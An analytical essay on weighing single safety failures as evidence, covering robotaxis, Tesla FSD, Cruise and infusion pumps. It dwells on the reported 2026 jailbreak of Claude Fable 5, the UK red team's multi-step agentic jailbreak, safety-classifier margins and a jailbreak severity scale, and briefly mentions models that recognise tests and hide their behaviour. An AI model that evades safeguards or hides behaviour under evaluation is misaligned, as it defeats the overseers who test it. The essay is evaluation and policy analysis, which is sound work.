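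A clean record on test prompts also doesn't automatically apply to real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from ordinary chatbot users. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring of models in use, and the monitoring at least draws on real requests.

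### Conclusions that need only one rate

The exact ratios in Kaur's table rarely carry over to a real system. A verified failure still proves that the system can fail, because that conclusion doesn't depend on any harm rate or on independent trials.

An evaluator can also put an upper bound on how much a successful attack proves without knowing what share of unsafe systems it breaks. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of acceptable systems the attack breaks. If the attack breaks half of acceptable systems, a success can at most double the odds that a system is unsafe.

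The strength of a clean result depends mainly on the share of unsafe systems the procedure catches. If it catches 58 percent, as the best tool in *AuditBench* did, it misses the other 42 percent. Even if the procedure never gave a false alarm, a clean result would then reduce the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of only 1/0.42, or about 2.4. If a model recognises the test and hides its behaviour, the true detection rate is lower and a clean result is weaker evidence.

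The same limit applies to a clean record in public use. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause a visible incident in that time. If the chance was 20 percent, the clean record lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by at most a fifth.

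## Deciding whether one failure should block deployment

A regulator who has worked out the odds that a system is unsafe still has to decide whether to allow it. Odds of 1 to 20 might be good enough for a service that recommends films and far too high for a lift. Kaur derives the decision from the losses that the two possible mistakes would cause. The expected loss from allowing the system is the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the cost of deploying an unsafe system. The expected loss from blocking it is the probability that it is acceptable, multiplied by the cost of a needless delay. Blocking is the better choice when the first loss is larger, which happens when

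$$\text{odds that the system is unsafe} > \frac{1}{L}, \qquad L = \frac{\text{cost of deploying an unsafe system}}{\text{cost of a needless delay}}$$

One failure changes the decision only if it carries the odds across 1/*L*. If the odds before the failure are *O* and the failure's likelihood ratio is Λ, that happens only when

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda O} < L < \frac{1}{O}$$

| Odds before the failure | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | The failure is decisive if *L* is between |
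|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 9 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.44 and 4 |
| 1 to 50 | 9 | 1 to 5.6 | 5.6 and 50 |
| 1 to 500 | 9 | 1 to 56 | 56 and 500 |
| 1 to 500 | 100 | 1 to 5 | 5 and 500 |
| 1 to 500 | 1.05 | 1 to 476 | 476 and 500 |

The top row shows the earlier example of a red team whose search breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. At *L* = 100, its success does not change the decision, because the regulator should have blocked the model before the search, when the odds were 1 to 4. The bottom row shows a search that breaks nearly every model, so its success almost never changes the decision.

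People who demand a block after one failure usually assume a high *L*. But a high *L* also implies that the system needed strong evidence of safety before its release. Kaur calculates how much evidence a regulator would need when starting from even odds with *L* set at 100. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer in 1 percent of trials and an acceptable model does so half as often, the regulator would need 915 independent trials without a harmful answer. If those rates are 0.01 percent and 0.005 percent, the regulator would need 92,097.

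The company and the public may also have different values of *L*. Suppose an unsafe system would cause $500 million of harm and a needless delay would cost $5 million, so that *L* is 100. If the company bears the whole cost of the delay but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its *L* is 10. If the odds that the system is unsafe were 1 to 50, the company would keep it running and the public would want it stopped, even if they agreed about all the evidence.

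### What determines the cost ratio

Suppose a hospital tests one of its infusion pumps, which drip medicine into a vein at a set rate, and the pump gives a double dose. The manufacturer needs ten days to investigate. Without the pumps, nurses would set the drips by hand.

The hospital gives 200 infusions a day. If all its pumps have the fault, the triggering conditions arise in one infusion in 1,000, and the pump then fails half the time, so the hospital can expect one double dose every ten days. An alarm lets the nurses stop 80 percent of double doses before they do harm, which leaves an expected 0.2 injured patients over ten days. Setting all 2,000 drips by hand over the same ten days would injure an expected 0.1 patients, if nurses make a harmful mistake once in 20,000 infusions.

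Keeping faulty pumps would therefore cause 0.1 more injuries than setting the drips by hand. Withdrawing sound pumps, which injure nobody in this example, would also cause 0.1, so *L* is 1 and the hospital should withdraw the pumps only if they are more likely faulty than not. The alarm doesn't change how often the pumps fail, but it gives someone time to act. Without it, *L* would be (1 − 0.1)/0.1, or 9, and the hospital should withdraw the pumps if the probability of a fault is above 10 percent.

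The calculation treats every injury as equally severe. If a double dose could kill and a badly set drip would only cause discomfort, *L* would be much higher.

Automated cars often give some warning too, through near misses and traffic violations. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses at least 19 times without hitting anyone, and the company had time to change the software. A chatbot may give somebody working instructions for a weapon with no earlier warning to the developer, who can't take the answer back. That justifies a high *L* even if few people would ever ask for them.

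The hospital also has to find out whether the failure belongs to a wider class. A loose part in one pump is a reason to remove that pump, while a software error would affect every pump that runs the same version. Similarly, if a car drives past a stopped school bus because its software misreads one unusual model of bus, the problem is small, but if the software ignores flashing red lights in general, the car may also drive onto a railway crossing. Jailbreaks can also be narrow or universal, a distinction that was central to Anthropic's objection to the US government's order against the company in 2026.

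### Measures short of a block

A regulator can often limit where or when a system operates, who may use it, or which functions it offers. Suppose a restriction leaves a share *c* of the expected harm and gives up a share *d* of the benefit. Comparing the expected losses as before gives two thresholds:

$$\text{restrict if odds} > \frac{d}{(1-c)L}, \qquad \text{block if odds} > \frac{1-d}{cL}$$

Suppose *L* is 100, and keeping robotaxis off school bus routes during bus hours removes 90 percent of the harm and 20 percent of the benefit. The regulator should then impose this restriction at odds above 1 to 450, and a full ban only at odds above 1 to 12.5. If the only choices were to allow the cars everywhere or ban them everywhere, the threshold for a ban would be 1 to 100. Having the restriction as an option therefore lets the regulator act on weaker evidence, but it also makes a full ban harder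 to justify.

A restriction is worth considering only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, and if someone knows which conditions to avoid. School buses run on a timetable, so a restriction can cover the hours when they are on the road. Disabling one function of a chatbot achieves little if the same jailbreak unlocks the others.

### Average safety and unacceptable behaviours

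These calculations add up injuries regardless of who is hurt or how, which is where the main dispute about automated cars begins. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argue that society should accept the cars once they are somewhat safer than human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model of 500 possible futures.

In one future that Kalra and Groves examined, self-driving cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. The 2020 starting date has passed, but the comparison depends mostly on the 20-year gap. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future examined, partly because Kalra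 and Groves expect the cars to improve faster the more they drive. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

Kalra and Groves were studying when to introduce the technology, not how to respond to one fault. A four-week block does far less harm than a 20-year one, but it can still do more harm than the fault. During the period when Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses, they drove about two million miles a week. On Waymo's published comparison, human drivers would have had one or two more serious-injury crashes than Waymo's cars over four weeks at that mileage. The illegal passes would have caused about 0.0004 injuries in those four weeks, on the estimate of one injury every 270 years, and about 0.002 at the pessimistic end of the range. If passengers had switched to ordinary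 cars, a nationwide block would have caused hundreds of times as much harm as it prevented.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that net risk alone should not settle the matter. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They expect the public to find this unacceptable, in their view for good reasons. One is that the risk has moved onto a vulnerable group. Another is that courts judge a driver by the facts of the case, and a person who has saved 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". They want a computer driver that runs a red light to face the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible.

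Koopman and Widen also doubt that comparing a car with the average car shows whether its automation is safe. New cars have safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, that many older ones lack. A car could therefore crash less often than the average car and still crash more often with its automation on than off. They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on, although their cars still crashed much less often than the average American car. They call this a risk subsidy, because the braking system offsets the added risk of the automation. The right baseline for judging the automation is the same car with a person driving it.

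The best counterargument is that the trade-off exists even if we refuse to make it. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that automated cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all the remaining victims are schoolchildren hit in crosswalks by cars running red lights. If nobody could fix the fault, banning the cars would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. Those deaths should count equally, even though most would happen in ordinary crashes that never make the news. Koopman accepts that his approach may save "not-quite-as-many" lives at first.

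His best answer is that regulators rarely face that choice. Engineers can usually correct a fault with a recognisable pattern, or an operator can avoid it by keeping the cars away from certain places. A company that is allowed to point to its average has less reason to do either. Kalra partly supports this position when she concedes that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". She concludes that the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She and Groves also acknowledge that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety.

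Koopman proposes eight minimum standards, all of which a car must meet. Among other things, the car must be no worse than human drivers on average, must not shift risk onto any identifiable group, and must obey traffic rules about as well as a reasonable person does. Once it meets every standard, he sees no reason to wait for perfection. The weakness of this scheme is that each added standard gives another party the power to block deployment.

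Even under Koopman's scheme, one failure doesn't automatically block deployment. A standard that no car may ever pass a stopped school bus would mean an infinite *L*, and nobody could meet it, because the chance of a future failure is never zero. Koopman mostly avoids this problem by comparing the cars with competent human drivers, who also make mistakes. But that kind of standard limits how often the cars may fail, and one failure is only weak evidence of how often they do. So the regulator still has to find out how often the cars fail and how often human drivers do.

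The two positions suit different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to allow a technology for years should give most weight to the average. When a tester has found a specific fault, it matters more whether the company can remove or avoid it at a reasonable cost. If it can, a good average doesn't justify leaving the fault in place. If it can't, and the cars still save lives overall, Kalra and Groves have the better argument, unless the people who bear the added risk get none of the benefit.

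### How many failures make a legal defect

American regulators' approach is much closer to Koopman and Widen's than to Kalra and Groves's. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no agency approves them before they go on sale. NHTSA's main power is to seek a recall when it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that NHTSA does this feature by feature and has hardly ever judged a vehicle by its overall crash rate.

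The legal test comes from *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Circuit, 1975), a federal appeals court ruling about wheels that broke on pickup trucks. GM had fitted 810,000 wheels of this type to about 200,000 trucks. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the count would have reached 1,503, or about one wheel in 540, if the government had contacted every owner it knew of with a broken wheel.

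GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies, and argued that only failures in trucks loaded within the specified weight limits should count. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause. The court rejected both arguments and held that a vehicle or part is defective if it fails a "significant number" of times in normal operation, which includes misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. GM's lawyer had said that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". Failures from ordinary ageing don't count, and the maker can escape liability by proving that the owners' abuse was gross and unforeseeable. The court sent the case back for a trial on how badly the owners had overloaded their trucks.

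A "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial. What counts depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to safety. The government doesn't have to identify an engineering cause. Once it proves a significant number of failures in a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the maker has to prove an excuse. But the government lost *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (D.C. Cir. 1988), a case about the brakes of GM's 1980 X-cars, because it hadn't proved a defect across the whole class of vehicles.

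A staged failure can't satisfy this test by itself. The judges wrote that Congress cared about daily use in all sorts of conditions, not "test data compiled by professional drivers on the manufacturer's proving grounds". They were responding to a carmaker that wanted to rely on its specifications, but the same reasoning applies to a critic's staged tests, so eight collisions with a dummy on one street don't count as eight failures in normal operation. The demonstration can show that a failure occurs under foreseeable conditions, such as when a school bus is stopped, and give investigators a reason to look for other failures.

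Tesla's argument that drivers must supervise its software resembles GM's claim that owners must respect the weight limits. A court that applied the ruling's reasoning to Tesla would probably regard a few seconds of inattention as foreseeable and a driver asleep in the back seat as gross abuse.

### Nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility

NHTSA needs much less evidence to start an investigation than to prove a defect. In October 2026 it opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supplied links to three videos, and nobody had reported a crash. The review will decide only whether to grant the petition.

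A longer inquiry concerns Tesla's FSD software in glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By 18 March 2026 the agency had counted nine, in which one person died and another was injured. It had also upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA (2026) estimated that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, so the agency was acting on about one known crash per 356,000 vehicles. Just Auto reported that it was examining six more possibly related crashes.

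Nine crashes were enough because they seemed to share a mechanism. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that in the crashes it reviewed, this software either didn't detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. A supervised system depends on the driver taking over in time, so a missing warning removes the main protection against its other faults.

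The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

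On 2 July 2026 NHTSA was still collecting evidence. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asks Tesla for the miles its cars drove each month under FSD, under its other driver-assistance modes and under manual control. With those figures, the agency could begin to compare crash rates, though it would still need to know how many of the miles were driven in poor visibility. It also asks how long before each crash the driver received the last visibility alert, and whether the car had the newer software. The answers should help show whether Tesla has already fixed the fault or only part of it.

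By then, nearly 21 months had passed since the inquiry began, which is a long time if the software is dangerous. But an order to disable FSD would have affected millions of cars, and drivers could prevent some of the crashes by watching the road. Both facts lower *L*. A milder measure than a block would be to require the software to hand over control earlier in glare or fog. That would work only if the software can recognise those conditions reliably, and the nine crashes are a reason to doubt that it can.

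### Cruise and the missing footage

California acted far more quickly against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* describes. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*.

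Just over three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that the department can suspend permits immediately when it sees an unreasonable risk to the public. Cruise needed a permit to operate, so the department didn't have to prove a significant number of failures first.

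Cruise called the crash an "extremely rare event", and exposure was low because few people end up under a robotaxi after another car has hit them. But the dangerous step was the attempt to pull over, and the car might have done the same after any collision that left a person underneath it. The department concluded from this one crash that Cruise's vehicles might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. The severity was high, and a passenger in the back seat could hardly have intervened.

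The second ground for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the California DMV's order, the video that officials saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the rest of the footage on 13 October. Cruise said in a statement reported by CBS News that it had shared information, including video, with the DMV and other regulators. That statement doesn't contradict the DMV's account, since Cruise could have shared part of the video first and the rest later.

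Withholding evidence can justify a block that the crash alone would not, because it weakens all the other evidence the company gave the regulator. Suppose an unsafe fleet had a 90 percent chance of having one serious incident by now, and an acceptable fleet would have had none. If the company always reports incidents, an unsafe fleet has a 10 percent chance of a clean record, so a clean record divides the odds that the fleet is unsafe by 10. If the company hides half of its incidents, that chance rises to 55 percent, and the same record divides the odds by only about 1.8. Discovering the concealment therefore raises the odds 5.5-fold, even without counting the incident itself.

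### Tests that the law sets in advance

In Europe, a single staged failure can stop a vehicle from going on sale. The manufacturer needs a government certificate, called type approval, and independent testers check the vehicle against published requirements. Koopman and Widen cite United Nations Regulation 157 as an example, which extends this approach to systems that keep a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic. If the car fails a required test, the manufacturer has to correct the fault and try again.

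The regulators choose the test before they see the result, so nobody has to ask how many other tests a critic tried first. They have also decided in advance that the conditions matter and which result is unacceptable. The drawback is that a manufacturer can design a car to pass the listed tests, and unlisted hazards go untested.

Britain has usually required companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Koopman and Widen observe that under both this principle and the American one, the question in practice is whether the maker could reasonably have reduced a particular risk further. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, proposed that an automated vehicle should qualify either through international type approval or by showing at least an equivalent level of safety. They also recommended that the vehicles should not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.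 The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then set the standard at careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparison.

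## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with unusually strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations access for defensive security work. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would have had a very capable hacking tool. Three days after the release, Anthropic switched off both versions for everybody in response to a US government order.

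### From Amazon's report to the order

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon called officials that night to share its report.

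Several calls followed between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026). The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone. Fable 5 was offline by 10 pm, according to The Decoder.

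The order was a poor match for the reported problem. Its terms let Americans keep using the model, although they can misuse a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. Another concern may explain the order's scope. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic told Semafor that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

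If the suspicion did influence the order, the case is a less clear example of one jailbreak causing a withdrawal. The government could have settled the question by publishing its reasons, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The order was most likely an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly.

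### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the bypass

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way to bypass the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's full abilities. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the government then acted "reluctantly". Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He described all this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of his account is second-hand.

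Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. Several of its sources said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. The official also claimed that Anthropic had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source added that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

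Both accounts could be partly true. Amodei may have declined to withdraw the model but been willing to repair it. A developer can switch off a model in minutes but usually needs longer to train and test a new safeguard, so officials who wanted an immediate result could have taken an offer of a later fix as a refusal.

A developer's attitude is relevant to the decision because the harm from a jailbreak depends partly on how long it goes unfixed. But that attitude has no bearing on how much the jailbreak unlocks, which needs separate evidence. Officials mostly gave evidence about the developer's attitude.

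### What was public on the day of the order

| Became public | Fact |
|---|---|
| 9 June | The UK AI Security Institute had found a separate jailbreak of Fable 5, short of a universal one |
| 12 June | The order and its scope, and Anthropic's claims that the bypass was narrow, that it exposed only minor flaws already known, and that other public models could find them too |
| 13 June | Amazon's role, Sacks's account of the refusal, and the first opinion from an outside expert who had read Amazon's report |
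| 30 June | Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and at least eight weaker models could write it too |
| July | The order had not gone through a review by other government departments |

On 12 June, nobody outside the government and the companies involved could check what the bypass did. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. But Anthropic had by then reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, and it described the result as "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Its statement was incomplete because it left out the exploit code, which Anthropic first mentioned 18 days later. Weaker models turned out to be able to produce the code, but readers on 12 June would have wanted to know about it.

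The government still hasn't published its evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call", but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when pressed, he said such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The order came less than a day after Amazon's call, which is little time to evaluate a new finding, but the US government had helped test the safeguards before the launch, so it already knew something about them.

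Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account, it is hard to see how their assessment could have supported the order, unless they thought even strong safeguards left too much risk.

### Whether the failure was real and what it unlocked

Anthropic confirmed that the bypass worked and later trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block it. Nobody has published how often the technique succeeded before that, or how many times Amazon tried it. Officials told Fox Business that five other companies had also found a workaround. Six independent confirmations would be much better evidence than one, but the officials did not name the five companies or explain whether they had repeated Amazon's result or found something else.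 On 12 June, Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and denied that it described a jailbreak. She called it "Defense Oriented Prompting" and said it showed capabilities defenders need (Ma 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). The method was a jailbreak by the usual definition, since Fable 5's safeguards were set to stop the request and did not. Her objection is about harm. A method can get past a safeguard without producing anything that helps an attacker, particularly when the developer has deliberately set the safeguard to block harmless requests too.

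Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that a dangerous one would be less likely to slip through. It calls this buffer a safety margin and argues that Amazon's technique reached only into that margin. That description fits the identification of known flaws better than it fits the exploit code, because a list Anthropic published after the model's return puts exploit development among the "high-risk dual use" activities that Fable 5 should block. Defenders do write such code to confirm that a flaw matters, but by Anthropic's own categories this part of the finding went beyond the margin.

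Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models to find out what the bypass added. Many weaker ones, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. These results suggest that an attacker who used the bypass for the tasks in Amazon's report would have gained almost nothing over using another model.

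This is good evidence about those tasks, although Anthropic had an interest in the result. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because if the flaws were simple and already known, every recent model, strong or weak, might recognise them. The administration claimed that the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos. Testing that claim would require applying the same technique to problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. If it failed on all 30 problems in a representative sample, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate on such problems would be about 10 percent.

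Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it does not describe a test of this kind. The administration has not published an example of such a capability. On the public record, Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon demonstrated, but nobody has shown how much further the technique could go.

### How hard the bypass was to find and who could use it

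Jassy raised the finding two days after the public release, but Amazon may have had access earlier, so the work may have taken more than two days. Neither company has published how many hours or attempts the finding took, so it can't be compared with the thousands of hours of testing before the launch, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute did report how long its separate jailbreak took. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a 9 June post by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. Within a few hours of access, the team had a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could "sometimes" get the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent, using software tools. Davies called this substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak.

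Anthropic called the flaw minor. SiliconANGLE presents this as a reply to the institute, but Anthropic was describing the demonstration behind the order. The institute's finding looks more serious than Amazon's, because the institute's jailbreak produced malicious answers and the team was able to extend it. The finding also appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement of 12 June that the company had received no disclosure of a concerning jailbreak "that led to a harmful result". Perhaps Anthropic meant harm in the real world, or help that only Mythos could give, but a reader who had seen Davies's post three days earlier would probably not have understood the statement that way.

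The institute's result doesn't show that Fable 5 was worse protected than its competitors. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. After more than two days with Fable 5, it had found only part of one. Two searches are too few for a precise comparison, but they favour Fable 5.

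Very few people could have used either bypass in June. Amazon reported its technique to Anthropic and the government and did not publish it. The danger was that somebody else would discover it or that the report would leak. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched those records for earlier uses of the technique. The result of such a search would have been direct evidence of exposure, but Anthropic's posts of 12 and 30 June don't mention one.

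### What a rule against any jailbreak would imply

Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The administration never announced such a standard. Sacks said that the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the bypass, and that a bypass which let people operate a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious. His rule would be closer to requiring developers to fix any serious jailbreak or withdraw the model. But there was no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were serious, so an official who heard about a new one could treat it as grounds for withdrawal regardless of its severity.

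Almost no model would stay available for long under the simpler rule. Suppose ten outside teams test each new model, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of finding some narrow jailbreak in the first month. The probability that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. If the developer improves its safeguards until each team's chance is 5 percent, the probability that at least one succeeds is still about 40 percent. The rule would also treat a jailbreak that extracts a textbook example the same as one that extracts a working attack on a power grid.

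Real defences show the same pattern. CNAS describes a test of one of Anthropic's defensive methods, completed by January 2026, in which red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. They found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, citing a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof shows that a developer could never satisfy a rule requiring that no successful prompts exist, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find, which a regulator needs to know.

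A strict rule would also discourage people from looking for jailbreaks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government and might keep more models in-house. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that outside researchers already lack a safe and reliable way to tell developers about jailbreaks, although developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. If every report could take a product off the market, developers would have even less reason to welcome reports, and competitors would have more reason to send them.

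The government had a reasonable argument for acting before it was certain. If the bypass had given attackers access to Mythos's full abilities, they could have done serious damage within days, and Anthropic could not have undone it. That justifies treating a mistaken delay as much worse than a mistaken withdrawal. But a narrower measure might have removed most of the risk. For example, Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request to an older model while it investigated, and kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic's eventual fix is similar. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, though it also causes more false alarms.

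The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Early in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was working on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The model was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

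| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Somebody who has the technique needs less skill and effort to turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each extra point means the harm is multiplied by some factor, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. If a jailbreak has zero capability gain over the baseline, the assessor rates it CJS-0 without scoring the other axes. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it.

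Anthropic's examples show the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks rates CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A jailbreak that produces a basic database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In another example, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding this flaw at different dates. Before the flaw was public, no other tool could find it, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak rates CJS-0. The rating changes because other tools can now find the flaw, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

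A score can also rise over time. A technique gets zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score once it is public, so a leak could move a jailbreak up a level. Assessors therefore have to date each rating and revise it when the baseline or the technique's secrecy changes.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that the bypass in the Amazon finding unlocked, which would mean zero capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. According to the administration, the bypass opened abilities that no other public model had, which would put the rating near the top of the scale. Using the scale in June would have shown both sides that the most important missing evidence was a comparison with other models, though it would not have settled the dispute.

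Measuring severity against the baseline means that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less severe, because attackers can already get the same help. This correctly measures the extra harm from one jailbreak, but as a guide for the industry it could lead each developer to excuse its own gaps by pointing to a competitor's. FAR.AI makes a related point in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

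### What the score leaves out

A jailbreak's rating depends on what it has been shown to unlock. But a narrow jailbreak may also be the first sign of a broader one, and the chance of this can matter more than the original finding. The UK institute's jailbreak first produced answers to single questions, and was then extended to produce malicious actions over several steps.

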